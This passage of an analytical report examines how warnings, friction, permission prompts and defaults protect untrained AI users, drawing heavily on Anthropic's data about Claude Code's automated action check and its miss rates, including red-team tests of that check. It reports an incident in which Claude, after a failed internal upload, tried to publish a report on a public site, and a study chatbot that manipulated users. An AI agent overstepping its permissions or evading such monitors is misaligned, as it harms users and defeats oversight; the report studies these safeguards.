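Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent. People agreed with wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83.3% when it was consistent. The contradictions arose by chance in three questions, so other features of those questions may account for part of the gap.

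Kim and colleagues suggest that software could find and highlight such contradictions. This would suit untrained users well, because they could see the problem without knowing anything about the subject. It would not catch the other nine wrong explanations, which were consistent.

### Descriptions of where a system fails

A developer can also tell users which kinds of cases the system handles badly. In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) asked 225 people to spot fake reviews or classify satellite images or birds. One group worked alone. A second had help from an AI and knew that it was 90% accurate overall. A third had help from the same AI, but saw a note whenever an item was of a type the AI handled badly, giving its accuracy for that type.

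These notes could improve joint accuracy because people corrected the AI on items that had a note and relied on it more on items that didn't. The benefit depended on how obvious the AI's failures already were and on whether people could find the right answer themselves. A parent who learns that a chatbot is often wrong about children's doses still doesn't know the correct dose, so the note should also include where to find it. Cabrera and colleagues advise developers to keep such descriptions simple, limit them to common or serious failures, and make clear what the user should do.

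Ford could have shown drivers a dashboard message whenever the car was going too fast for its cruise control to slow for stopped vehicles. The car measures its own speed, so the message would appear exactly when it was needed. It is much harder to time a hedge in a chatbot's answer that well. But regular motorway drivers would see the message on nearly every trip and would probably stop noticing it.

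It is hard to find chatbot failures that are easy to describe. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, grouped 4,900 school mathematics problems by skill and looked for skills on which a model got at least a third of its answers wrong. GPT-3.5 Turbo had five such skills, which accounted for 37.6% of its errors. GPT-4o, a stronger model, had one, which accounted for 11.2%. A user who learned GPT-4o's weak spot would get no warning of the other 89% of its errors. The two models also had different weak spots, so users would have to learn new ones after an update.

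In a user study, Stringham and colleagues found that teaching people a model's failure patterns helped them predict when it would be wrong, but didn't raise the joint accuracy of person and model. They argue that prediction is the better measure of teaching, because someone may rightly distrust an answer and still be unable to solve the problem. Recognising the error may be enough for safety if the person can then ask a pharmacist, but it helps much less if they have nobody to ask.

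### Advice to see a professional

Chatbots very often tell people to consult a professional. In *Curbside Chatbots*, published in November, Flathers, Noorily and colleagues (2026) measured how often 41 models do this. They wrote 19 mental health cases from three points of view: a clinician describing a patient, a caregiver describing a relative, and a person describing themselves. They followed each with five questions, such as whether the model would recommend medication, and collected 35,055 answers.

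The models recommended seeing a professional in 95% of answers to patients and caregivers and 66% of answers to clinicians. All 41 models gave this advice less often to clinicians, but the gap varied widely. Claude Opus 4.5 gave it in 86% of its answers to patients and 18% of its answers to clinicians. Grok 4.3 gave it in 98% and 95%, respectively.

The exact rates are uncertain. GPT-5.6 Luna identified the advice in the answers, and found it more often than the human coders who checked a sample. Those coders agreed with each other on only 77% of answers. The researchers also sent the questions directly to the models, without the extra instructions and safety layers that consumer chatbots add.

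It seems sensible to send patients but not psychiatrists to a doctor, though the model can't see who is typing and has to rely on how people describe themselves and how they write. The clinicians' messages used medical shorthand and named the diagnosis in all 17 cases that had one, while the patients' messages were casual, had spelling mistakes, and named it in only seven. The audit can't show which of these differences changed the answers.

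A patient who copies a diagnosis and symptoms from a clinic letter could easily look like a clinician. If the model treated them as one, the share of answers without advice to see a professional would rise from 5% to 34%. An impatient user can also claim to be a doctor, which is foreseeable misuse. A safety case that relies on the advice to see a professional therefore needs evidence about how often the model misidentifies who is asking.

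The models also recommended different treatments to clinicians and patients. When Flathers and colleagues asked them an open-ended question about treating binge-eating disorder, the models suggested lisdexamfetamine, the only drug approved for it in the United States, in 92% of answers to clinicians and 18% of answers to patients. They included a dose in 70 of 240 mentions to clinicians, but in only 4 of 265 mentions to patients and caregivers. A patient who writes like a patient may therefore never hear of the approved drug. If a model mistakes a patient for a clinician, it might tell them what dose of a stimulant to use without advising them to see anyone.

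Developers could restrict detailed answers to tools that verify who is asking. Flathers and colleagues consider guessing this from the text brittle and potentially unfair. For now, they favour giving everyone cautious information and auditing it often.

The audit measured what the models wrote, so it can't show whether anyone would go to a doctor as a result. Advice to see a doctor that appears in 95% of answers also resembles a standing warning, because it doesn't help people tell an urgent problem from a minor one. A chatbot could make the advice more informative by saying how soon to go and which symptom is the reason.

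### Reminders about machines and breaks

Companion chatbots, which people use for friendship, romance or emotional support, raise a different problem. The danger may be that a user grows too attached to the system, even if everything it says is accurate. Several American states have responded by requiring reminders that the companion is a machine. Higley (2026), in *Ask the expert*, describes the laws in New York and California, and Subramanian (2026), in *A UX Design Perspective on Improving AI Safety*, describes the one in Washington. As enacted, their main reminder rules are:

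| State | Who gets reminders | How often | What they say |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York, since November 2025 | All users | At the start, then at least every three hours | The companion is not human and cannot feel human emotion |
| California, since January 2026 | Users the company knows are minors | At least every three hours | The companion is not human, and the user should take a break |
| Washington, from January 2027 | All users | At the start, then at least every three hours, or every hour for minors | The companion is not human |

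California also requires a notice for users of any age if a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human. New York doesn't require its opening notice more than once a day.

The repeated reminders respond only to how long the user has been chatting. A 15-year-old in California who talks to a companion for two hours every evening might never get a break reminder, while someone who spends three hours on a harmless fantasy story would get one.

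The public health researcher Linnea Laestadius and the media researcher Celeste Campos-Castillo criticised the identity reminders in an opinion paper in February 2026. They reject the assumption that people get attached to chatbots because they forget that they aren't talking to a human, according to UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*. In several studies, people in relationships with chatbots knew that their companions were not human and formed strong attachments anyway. Some may confide in a chatbot because, unlike a person, it won't judge them or gossip. Confiding tends to deepen attachment, so reminders meant to weaken the bond could strengthen it.

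The researchers also worry that reminders could distress users. Some users already feel sad that a companion who comforts them isn't real, and a reminder may make an isolated person feel even more alone. At worst, they fear it could encourage suicidal thoughts in someone who wants to join the chatbot in its own world. They think reminders are probably less risky in less emotional conversations, and they want research on when to pause the reminders.

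There is also a reasonable case for the reminders. Some users, such as young children or people with delusions, may not be sure what they are talking to, and a true statement once every three hours is a small imposition on everyone else. In *AI Chatbots* (2026), Virginia's Joint Commission on Technology and Science argues for regulating chatbots before the science is settled. It acknowledges that there is little evidence that particular design features cause emotional harm across the population, but it considers the known cases serious enough to act on and points out that lawmakers waited too long with social media. This supports acting early, though not necessarily with reminders.

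Studies of attached users support the claims that these users know they are talking to a machine and that confiding is linked to closeness. But neither side bases its case on an experiment with the reminders themselves. One side infers from these studies that a reminder would increase attachment or distress, and the other infers that it would protect people who are confused.

Break reminders serve a separate purpose, which is to address the length of the conversation. JCOTS lists features that prolong conversations as a risk, and OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards can weaken in long exchanges. A break might help with both problems, provided the user takes it and then starts a new conversation.

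Measurements of similar tools for social media suggest that many users won't act on a reminder. In 2023 TikTok began asking teenagers for a passcode to continue after 60 minutes of use in a day. TikTok's tests found that this cut average daily use from about 108.5 minutes to 107, according to internal documents that NPR and Kentucky Public Radio reported in 2024. In *Digital Addiction* (2022), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song found a larger effect among adults who set their own daily limits, whose use of social media, web browsers and YouTube fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%. Those adults chose their limits, but users of companion chatbots get reminders because the law requires them.

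A disclaimer may do little for someone who is already attached to a chatbot. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with a Character.AI chatbot that played a character from *Game of Thrones*. His mother's lawsuit alleged that the chatbot had told him it loved him and had engaged in sexual conversations with him. Subramanian recounts that the site displayed a line in small text at the time: "Remember: Everything Characters say is made up!" Character.AI and Google agreed to settle the case in January 2026, so no jury decided whether that line was an adequate warning.

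The disclaimer was true and easy to understand, and Setzer may well have believed it. But people cry over characters they know are invented, and the disclaimer gave him no guidance on what to do about his feelings. It also stayed the same whatever he wrote. An hourly reminder like Washington's would mostly have repeated what the disclaimer implied.

Subramanian argues that when a child talks about self-harm, the system should connect them with crisis services, trained professionals and trusted adults. New York, California and Washington all require companies to have protocols for referring users at risk of suicide to crisis services. Such a referral is fully in-context disclosure because it responds to what the user has written and offers a next step. But it depends on the system detecting the danger, which it can fail to do. ChatGPT Health's crisis banner disappeared when researchers added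 normal laboratory results to a suicidal patient's message.

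## Confirmation prompts, delays and other friction

A user can scroll past a hedge or a crisis banner. Friction is harder to ignore because it puts an extra step, delay or question before an action or an answer. A banking app might ask a customer to retype the amount before a large transfer, and a coding agent might wait until its user approves a command. This is meant to interrupt an automatic response so that the person judges the particular case. But people can learn to complete the extra step automatically, and then it takes up their time without protecting them.

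### Three kinds of friction

Chen and Gero (2026), in *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, collected 73 designs from 24 recent papers and found that most used one of three mechanisms. They then built two chatbots around each:

| Mechanism | Chatbot designs |
|---|---|
| Asking the user to contribute | The user must write at least 20 words and gets an answer about half as long as the prompt; or the user drafts an answer before the chatbot replies |
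| Restricting access | The answer stays blurred unless the user holds down four keys at once; or it appears for only 15 seconds at a time |
| Reshaping the output | The chatbot gives one sentence per turn; or it replies only with questions |

A permission prompt stops an agent from running a command until the user responds, but one click approves the command even if the user hasn't read it. If the user had to type the name of the folder the agent was about to delete, it would be harder to approve the deletion without reading the prompt.

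### One dangerous command

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, long relied on permission prompts by default. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment on how well these prompts work. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage, because only the text of the prompt had changed. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour mattered.

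Only 143 of the 1,053 testers (13.6%) rejected the command. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An earlier post, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, calls this approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. It resembles the habituation researchers have found with security warnings.

Fatigue explains only part of the failure, however. Even early in a session, about 83% of testers approved the dangerous command, compared with 86.4% on average, so keeping every user as alert as these testers were at the start would still let most dangerous commands through. The decline may also partly reflect differences between people. Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomized the position of the dangerous prompt, and testers who had already answered 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest.

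The testers had no project of their own to lose, so they may have been less careful than they would be at home. But they knew they were being evaluated, which usually makes people more careful, and they did this kind of work professionally. Someone who can't read a computer command would presumably do no better.

Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the experiment cannot show how the catch rate varies between people. Everyone might catch about one in seven such commands, or a seventh of people might catch nearly all of them and the rest none. In the second case, the prompt would not protect most users. The experiment also cannot show whether people become more careful after a narrow escape.

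### Adding a person to an automated check

Anthropic also ran the 1,053 dangerous commands through its automated check, which has since replaced most prompts by default. The check is a second AI model that reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed action. It blocks actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. It stopped 937 of the commands (89%), and this rate did not change with session length.

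Anthropic reports that the check blocked 800 commands that people approved, and that people rejected six that the check allowed. The rest follows by subtraction:

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person rejected it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If a command could run only when both the person and the check allowed it, together they would stop 943 of the 1,053 commands, or 89.6%. That is six more than the check would stop alone, a gain of about half a percentage point. For that gain, the maker would have to keep interrupting every user with every prompt.

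People also did worse on the commands that the check missed. They caught six of those 116 commands (5%), compared with 13.6% of commands overall. If people and the check had failed independently, people would have caught about 16. A gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance. Some of the commands were probably hard for both to recognise, so a safety case that multiplied the two miss rates would overstate the benefit of having both.

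If the maker lets a person's approval overrule the check, the person can make the check less effective. Only the 137 commands that both the person and the check caught would stay blocked, and the catch rate would fall from 89% to 13%. This assumes that people would respond to a prompt about a flagged command as they did to an ordinary prompt. They would probably be more careful with a rare prompt that gave a reason for the block, but the experiment didn't test that.

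The 89% figure has limits. Anthropic sells the product and used the study to justify the change. The planted commands were also clearly dangerous, whereas an agent that oversteps its instructions often appears to be solving the user's problem. In an earlier Anthropic test, the check missed 17% of 52 real actions of this kind from employees' sessions. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, later attacked the check with synthetic examples. The check missed 12% of these before Anthropic strengthened it and 7% afterwards.

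Evidence from real use also favours the check, but less conclusively. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those that used the check. Users weren't randomly assigned to manual approval or the check, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

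Judging by the check's mistakes, it may be better to ask users what they meant than to ask them to approve everything. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check detected the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had consented to. For example, a request to "clean up" a proposed code change doesn't clearly give permission to overwrite the project's shared history. The user knows what they meant, even if they don't know whether the command is safe. A prompt could read, "This will permanently replace your colleagues' version. Did you want that?" An untrained person could answer that question, though Anthropic hasn't published a test of prompts like it.

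Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. This is sensible advice for someone who will study the change carefully, but the experiment gives little reason to expect that of a person who has been clicking "approve" all afternoon.

### Approving plans and single commands

Claude Code can also present a plan before it starts work. Users reject 39% of these plans but only 3% of individual permission requests, and Anthropic takes the difference as a sign that people examine plans more closely.

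Neither figure measures how often users catch harmful actions. Most commands are harmless, so even a perfectly careful user would approve nearly all of them. The evidence of carelessness comes from the planted commands. A user who prefers a different approach may also reject a safe plan, which is a normal way to ask for changes.

Even so, people can probably judge a plan better than a permission request. They usually see a plan once, before the work starts, while permission requests can interrupt them dozens of times during it. A plan also describes the task in ordinary language, so the user can compare it with what they asked for. Someone who couldn't interpret a deletion command would still notice a step that said "delete all photos from before 2020". Rejecting a plan also causes little disruption, whereas rejecting a command holds up a task that the user wants finished.

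This suggests asking about the user's goals at the start and interrupting less often later. But a plan can't list what an agent will do when something goes wrong. In one incident inside Anthropic, when an upload of a report to an internal drive failed, Claude tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site instead. Someone who had approved the internal upload would have had no reason to expect this. An automated check blocked the attempt and prompted the user to decide what to do next. Plan approval therefore needs a second safeguard that detects when the agent departs from the plan.

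### Making people think before they accept advice

People can approve a bad plan as easily as a bad command, and researchers have tried to make them think harder before approving. The method comes from medicine, where a "cognitive forcing function" is a step that interrupts quick judgement as a decision is being made. A doctor might have to work through a checklist, take a "time-out" before settling on a diagnosis, or explicitly rule out an alternative.

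Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, applied this idea to AI advice. They showed 199 people in the United States pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with something similar in flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time and explained its suggestions. Buçinca and colleagues tested three kinds of friction: people had to make their own choice first, wait 30 seconds for the advice, or click a button to see it. The three didn't differ significantly from each other, so these figures combine them:

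| When the AI chose the wrong ingredient | No AI | Ordinary advice | Advice with friction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person found the right one | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Person followed the AI | – | 64% | 48% |
| Person made a different mistake | – | 27% | 26% |

Friction led people to reject 52% of the AI's wrong suggestions, up from 36% without it, but people who had no AI still did much better on the same questions.

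Across all the questions, people found the right ingredient 57% of the time with friction and 56% without it. Friction helped when the AI was wrong, so the averages imply that it hurt when the AI was right, lowering accuracy on those questions from about 72% to 67%. That may be a good trade where a wrong answer can injure someone and ignoring a right one does little harm, but it is a bad trade where the ignored answer is advice to go to hospital.

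Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested friction in the review of AI plans. They asked 214 people to review an AI's plans and drafts for five writing tasks, such as summarising a news article. Three of the plans contained a planted error, such as a missing step. Before giving their final verdict, one group had to identify an assumption behind a step in the plan. Another had to consider what would happen if the most important step failed or changed. A third group did both, and a control group only clicked "Proceed".

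The experiment doesn't establish that any of the questions helped, although Ghosh and colleagues conclude that the question about assumptions was the most effective at reducing overreliance. That question did significantly better than the what-if question, but no group differed significantly from the control group, who clicked "Proceed". When the researchers adjusted for the task and for differences between participants, people who answered the question about assumptions had lower odds of judging the AI's work accurately than the control group did. A benefit may have been hard to detect because everyone, including the control group, had to rate the AI's work twice, which is itself a kind of friction.

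Forcing also failed in a study of a more serious decision, in which 373 people judged the risk of violence in psychiatric cases with help from a biased AI (Vejandla, Ray and colleagues, 2026). None of the three forcing measures tested reduced the bias that the AI's recommendations introduced, according to *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2026). The result may differ from that of the meal experiment because people had nothing to check the AI's advice against, so more thought was of little use. Someone who looks again at a picture of a meal can spot the potatoes that the AI overlooked, but nothing so obvious shows that a risk estimate is biased.

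Poonsiriwong and colleagues found that a simple warning could work without forcing. They asked 150 people to plan a trip and research a presentation with a chatbot that sometimes steered them, for instance by praising a hotel that had lower ratings and a higher price than the alternative. A separate program monitored the conversation and warned some participants when it detected manipulation. People followed the steered recommendations 71.7% of the time without a warning and 53.7% with one.

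Another group got the same warning but had to write a reply before continuing. The researchers had predicted that this version would work best, but its members followed the recommendations 63.0% of the time, which wasn't significantly different from either of the other groups. Each group had only 30 people, so the written reply may have helped a little or done some harm. The result does show that designers shouldn't assume that requiring more effort from users will protect them better.

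Withholding information to make people think has had similarly modest results. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (de Jong, Paananen and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments in which people received AI suggestions for finding the shortest path through a network or correcting a short text. Partial explanations, which left people to work out the rest, reduced overreliance compared with no explanation, but full explanations reduced it more. In these tasks, people could check an explanation for themselves, unlike with the difficult factual questions on which explanations made people more likely to accept wrong answers.

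Results in this field are often mixed. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies of whether people accept AI advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. The interventions, which included explanations as well as friction, improved this ability in seven studies, worsened it in five and had no explicit effect in six. Twenty of the 22 studies used novices, who are roughly comparable to the untrained users this report covers.

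### What friction costs

To test their six designs, Chen and Gero asked 24 people to write eight paragraphs of 50 to 80 words, one with each design, one with an ordinary chatbot and one with no AI. All six designs significantly increased workload and frustration compared with the ordinary chatbot, and they also took longer. People needed 3.15 minutes on average with the ordinary chatbot and more than twice as long with the design that required 20-word prompts. Every design took longer on average than writing the paragraph without AI, which removes an important reason for using a chatbot.

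In return, people felt that the writing was more their own, and they remembered more of it with five of the six designs. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average recall score was 0.38 with the ordinary chatbot and about 0.78 with the one that only asked questions. These results matter for education, but Chen and Gero didn't test whether anyone caught an error, and someone can remember a paragraph well without knowing that it is wrong.

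Some participants got around the friction. One reached the minimum length by adding strings of repeated letters to a prompt, and another pasted in text that the chatbot had written earlier. Drivers who nudge the steering wheel to silence an alert do much the same thing. These systems measure text length or wheel movement, which are easier to produce than thought or attention, and users learn to produce those instead. Many Claude Code users turn their permission prompts off.

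Friction also annoys people when it doesn't fit what they are doing. One participant wanted facts to support an argument they had already chosen, but the chatbot kept asking questions. Another described writing 100 words to get 50 back as "not a good trade-off". In the meal experiment, people rated the versions with friction as more complex, though they weren't significantly less willing to use them. But the more people liked and trusted a version, the worse they tended to do when the AI was wrong.

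The benefits may also go mainly to people who need them less. Psychologists use the term "need for cognition" for how much a person enjoys effortful thinking. Buçinca and colleagues compared participants who scored high and low on it:

| Right answers when the AI was wrong | Ordinary advice | With friction |
|---|---|---|
| Best replacement, high need for cognition | 2% | 11% |
| Best replacement, low need for cognition | 3% | 6% |
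| Ingredient to remove, high need for cognition | 8% | 29% |
| Ingredient to remove, low need for cognition | 9% | 26% |

Only people who enjoy thinking hard got significantly better at the whole task, which included finding the best replacement. But they and the other participants improved by similar amounts at identifying the ingredient to remove, where the AI had gone wrong. For safety, noticing the mistake may matter more than finding the ideal answer, so the inequality in this experiment is smaller than the headline result suggests. The violence-risk study is more worrying, because forcing failed particularly among people with a low need for cognition.

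*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) explains such results by proposing that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against what they expect to gain, and that forcing changes the effort. A designer can make it less convenient to accept an answer without thought, as a 30-second wait does, or make the answer easier to check. Poonsiriwong and colleagues report that in five experiments from the same work, with 731 people, explanations reduced overreliance only when checking them took less effort than solving the task. A prompt that displays the folder's contents next to the delete button may therefore do more good than one that makes the user wait.

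### When an interruption is worth it

Friction is most likely to work when it is rare, specific and placed before a consequential or irreversible step. Researchers have tested some of these conditions much more than others.

Indirect evidence suggests that confirmation prompts and warnings work better when people see them rarely. In one study, people rejected fewer dangerous commands after seeing many prompts. In another, Chrome's redesigned security warning, which most people rarely saw, kept its effect. But neither study randomly assigned some people to see fewer prompts, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

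Researchers have partly tested whether specific warnings work better than general ones. The warning that reduced compliance with the steering chatbot appeared at the moment of manipulation and named the suspected type. A general briefing on the same tactics before the conversation didn't significantly reduce compliance. The two differed in timing as well as content, so the experiment can't separate the effects of specificity and timing.

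None of these experiments compared friction before irreversible steps with friction before reversible ones. The argument for adding it before irreversible steps is that it can prevent greater losses. Interrupting an agent before it overwrites a file that the user can restore saves them a minute of repair at most, while interrupting it before it deletes the only copy could save years of work. Designers should also avoid adding friction before the safe option, such as advice to call an ambulance.

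An automated check can make prompts both rarer and more specific. Suppose an agent proposes 10,000 commands, ten of them dangerous (an invented proportion). If the user has to approve every command, one prompt in 1,000 will be for a dangerous one. Anthropic's check wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in an early test and caught 89% of the planted commands. At those rates, if the agent asked only about blocked commands, the user would see about 49 prompts, and nine of them, nearly one in five, would be for dangerous commands. The agent could also say what triggered each prompt.

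Users would have much better reason to read those 49 prompts, but they could also let a dangerous command through at each one. The maker would need to measure how often users approved dangerous commands, because the 13.6% catch rate comes from people who had seen almost nothing but harmless requests. For the most serious actions, a maker can leave out the "approve" button. Anthropic designed its check never to approve sending a user's code or secrets to an outside destination. A user who wants to send them has to switch out of the automatic mode or run the command personally, which is very hard to do by reflex.

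## Defaults and protections that need no action from the user

Even a rare, well-placed prompt requires a moment of the user's attention, and a warning doesn't protect someone who ignores it. A protective default works without that attention because it is what the system does when the user makes no choice. For example, if an agent can initially read only one folder, that limit protects people who have never opened the settings.

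### Why people keep defaults

*Partitioning default effects* (2011) lists three reasons people stay with a preselected option. Changing it takes effort. People may read it as a recommendation from whoever designed the choice. And they judge the alternatives against the option they already seem to have, so switching can feel like giving something up.

Defaults have a large effect on average, but it is hard to predict. *When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) combined 58 data sets covering 73,675 people. In yes-or-no choices, preselecting an option raised the share of people who ended up with it by about 27 percentage points. Forty-six data sets showed a significant effect in the expected direction, ten showed no significant effect, and in two the default backfired. Defaults had a stronger effect when they looked like a recommendation or the status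 quo. The effort needed to switch made no measurable difference, but few of the studies had varied it.

People seem to rely on defaults most when they are hurried. In the experiments in *The Limits of Defaults* (2021), preselecting the desired option helped when people had little time to decide, but made little or no difference when they had longer. Defaults therefore suit safety measures for inattentive users, because they most influence the people least likely to check anything.

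The same paper describes an organ donation experiment that suggests how to choose a default. When donation was the default, 82% of people agreed to donate, compared with 42% when it wasn't. When there was no default and people had to choose, 79% chose to donate. The donation default therefore came much closer than the other default to what people chose when they had to think about it.

The benefit of a default can also shrink over time. In a study of retirement saving, 86% of new employees joined a plan that enrolled them automatically, compared with 50% when they had to sign up. But *Smaller than We Thought?* (Choi, Laibson and colleagues, 2024) found that many employees later changed jobs, withdrew their savings when they left, or opted out of automatic increases. In the long run, automatic enrolment raised saving by only 0.6% of income, compared with an earlier estimate of 2.2% (InvestmentNews,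 *401(k) auto features don't help savings as much as thought, researchers find*). An AI maker that counts how many users keep a safety setting on the first day could likewise overestimate how well the setting protects them.

### From checking the padlock to encryption by default

Web browsers are a clear example of a default replacing a check by the user. On an unencrypted connection, someone on the same network may be able to read or alter what a person and a website send each other. For years, browsers showed a padlock on encrypted pages and left users to look for it. In *The Emperor's New Security Indicators* (2007), Schechter and colleagues removed the signs of encryption from a bank's login page, and every participant still entered their password.

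Browser makers and website owners eventually took on the work of securing connections themselves. Free certificates made encryption cheap for small sites, Chrome began labelling every unencrypted site "Not secure" in 2018, and since 2021 it has tried the encrypted version of an address first. According to Google's *HTTPS by default* (2025), encrypted connections rose from roughly 30–45% of browsing in Chrome in 2015 to 95–99% around 2020. Most users did not know anything had changed. In 2023 Chrome dropped the padlock, which many people had misread as a sign that a site was trustworthy.

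Encryption was an unusually good candidate for a default because it places almost no burden on the user and a browser can determine with certainty whether a connection is encrypted. A chatbot can't verify a medical answer in the same way. Even with encryption, a fake bank website can steal a password.

### Sandboxes, read-only modes and undo

AI agents can have similar protective defaults. The simplest ones limit what the agent can reach. In a sandbox, a program runs in a closed-off part of the computer so that a mistake can't spread. Claude Code has an optional sandbox, in which the operating system restricts where commands can write and blocks their network access except to sites they have approval to reach. A read-only mode is stricter. In Claude Code's plan mode, for example, the agent normally can't edit the user's files until the user approves its plan.

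These limits don't depend on anyone recognising a dangerous command, but they hinder useful work. Anthropic describes sandboxing as safe but high-maintenance, because each new ability needs configuring. A sandbox protects only what is outside it. According to Anthropic's documentation, a sandboxed command can still delete the agent's working folder. By default, the agent can also retry a command outside the sandbox, subject to the usual permission checks, unless the user turns on a strict setting.

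Some mistakes will happen, and undo reduces the harm they cause. In the formula for expected harms, it gives the user a second chance to catch a hazard. It is easier for an untrained user to notice that their photos are missing than to work out beforehand what a command will do, and they have days or weeks to notice if the product keeps a copy.

Claude Code relies on undo for routine edits. The agent can change most files in the project folder without review, because developers can inspect the changes through version control, software that stores earlier versions of each file. This suits programmers, but someone who points an agent at a folder of tax documents may never have heard of version control, so a consumer product would have to keep the old versions itself. Undo also doesn't help once an agent has sent an email or published a secret.

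### Private chats that Google could find

A private default can fail when people don't understand the choice to leave it, as happened with ChatGPT in 2025. Conversations were private, but a user could create a link to one and tick a box labelled "Make this chat discoverable". Windows Central's *ChatGPT chats won't show up on Google anymore* reports that almost 4,500 conversations appeared in Google results, some with personal details about mental health. *OpenAI will no longer let ChatGPT conversations be discoverable on Google* (Morris, 2025) reports that OpenAI first called the label "sufficiently clear", then removed the option because it gave people too many opportunities to share things by accident.

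The share button in Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot, created a link for sending a conversation to someone. The company left those links open to search engines and gave users no checkbox to control this. Fortune (2025) reported more than 370,000 indexed conversations, while a search reported in BBC's *Hundreds of thousands of Grok chats exposed in Google results* found nearly 300,000. The conversations included medical questions and at least one password.

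The organ donation experiment suggests testing such a setting by asking what most people would choose if they had to decide. Hardly anyone who sends a friend a conversation about an illness would also choose to make it searchable on Google. A good default would therefore let the friend read the conversation but keep it out of search engines, without requiring the user to know what indexing is.

Shared Claude conversations appeared in Google results too, most recently in July 2026. Some reportedly contained names, addresses and the keys to cryptocurrency wallets. Anthropic told Nolan (2026, *A trove of users' seemingly private conversations with Anthropic's Claude AI chatbot*) that it didn't give search engines lists of shared chats, and that people who shared a conversation were making it public. That is technically accurate, but it relies on users knowing that a link meant for one person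 is a public web page. Shared Claude pages now carry an instruction telling search engines not to list them, and users can switch a link off. Anthropic acknowledges that it can't control copies or links that someone posts publicly. A link that opened only for a named recipient would protect more people, though it would be less convenient.

### Whose interests a default serves

AI companies choose their products' defaults, and their interests can differ from their users'. In August 2025, Anthropic began asking Claude's consumer users to let it train models on their conversations, and extended storage from 30 days to five years for those who agreed. The Verge reported that the switch in the consent window was on by default. Users could turn it off, but a company that wanted to limit data retention would have left it off by default.

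Some leaks come from settings that users never see. *Penny for Your Prompts* (Bekos, Tsouvalas et al., 2026) tested the websites of 42 chatbots in their default configuration. Twenty-one sent conversation titles to outside tracking companies, and nine sent the user's exact words. Many chatbots write a short title for each conversation and put it in the title of the web page. Tracking scripts routinely read page titles on any website, and on a chatbot the title can reveal, for example, that the user asked about anxiety medication. Of the 13 general-purpose chatbots that leaked titles or prompts, 11 also gave trackers the user's email address.

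Bekos and colleagues think the trackers captured the conversations inadvertently. The researchers accepted every cookie request, so a user who refused might leak less. Still, chatbot companies can do better. *Tracking Conversations* (Jazlan, Vekaria and colleagues, 2026) found that 17 of 20 chatbots shared some information with third parties in an ordinary chat, but detected no exposure of content or identity in the private modes that some of them offered. However, the user has to know about private mode and select it every time. Private mode also usually turns off the chatbot's memory, which many people want, so a better default would keep the memory and drop the trackers. Virginia's JCOTS recommends that legislation set privacy-respecting defaults and let people choose other settings.

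### How Claude Code reviews an action

An automated review doesn't confine an agent to a sandbox or ask the user about every step. Claude Code's version, which Anthropic calls auto mode, works in this order:

1. The software applies any rules the user has set for allowing, blocking or asking about particular actions. It ignores rules so broad that they would let almost any command through.
2. It lets the agent read files and edit most files in the project folder without further review. It asks the user the first time the agent wants to read a file elsewhere.
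3. It sends nearly everything else to the second AI model, the automated check. That model doesn't see the agent's explanations, so the agent can't talk it into approving something. It doesn't see the web pages or files the agent has read either, which makes it harder for hostile text in them to influence the decision.
4. If the reviewing model blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer route to the same goal.
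5. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and the user gets approval prompts again. Approving the prompted action restarts it.

In the version Anthropic first described, the third step had two stages. A quick yes-or-no filter that erred towards blocking checked each action, and a slower check then reviewed whatever the filter had flagged. The filter alone wrongly blocked 8.5% of harmless actions. The second stage cut that to 0.4% but raised the share of real overreaching actions that got through from 6.6% to 17%. Anthropic accepted more missed overreaching actions in return for fewer interruptions, and that choice applies to everyone who keeps the default.

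Claude Code also needs safe defaults for when the user is away. If the review returns no verdict, Claude Code blocks the action. If a command would delete something as important as the home folder, Claude Code running in a terminal gives the user two minutes to respond and refuses the command if they don't.

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* called the original default of constant prompts "purposefully conservative" and offered automated review as an option. On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans, and it has since extended the default to Claude Code's other plans. In late October, it began making auto mode the default in most Claude apps.

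The October step extends the argument to ordinary app users, whom it may not fit. Anthropic's published safety data cover Claude Code, whose users are mostly programmers, and the testers who caught only 13.6% of planted commands were professionals. The review may protect app users even better, since they would probably catch fewer dangerous actions themselves. But they will also give vaguer instructions, and the review often goes wrong by misjudging what the user has consented to.

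### Why the production comparison isn't a trial

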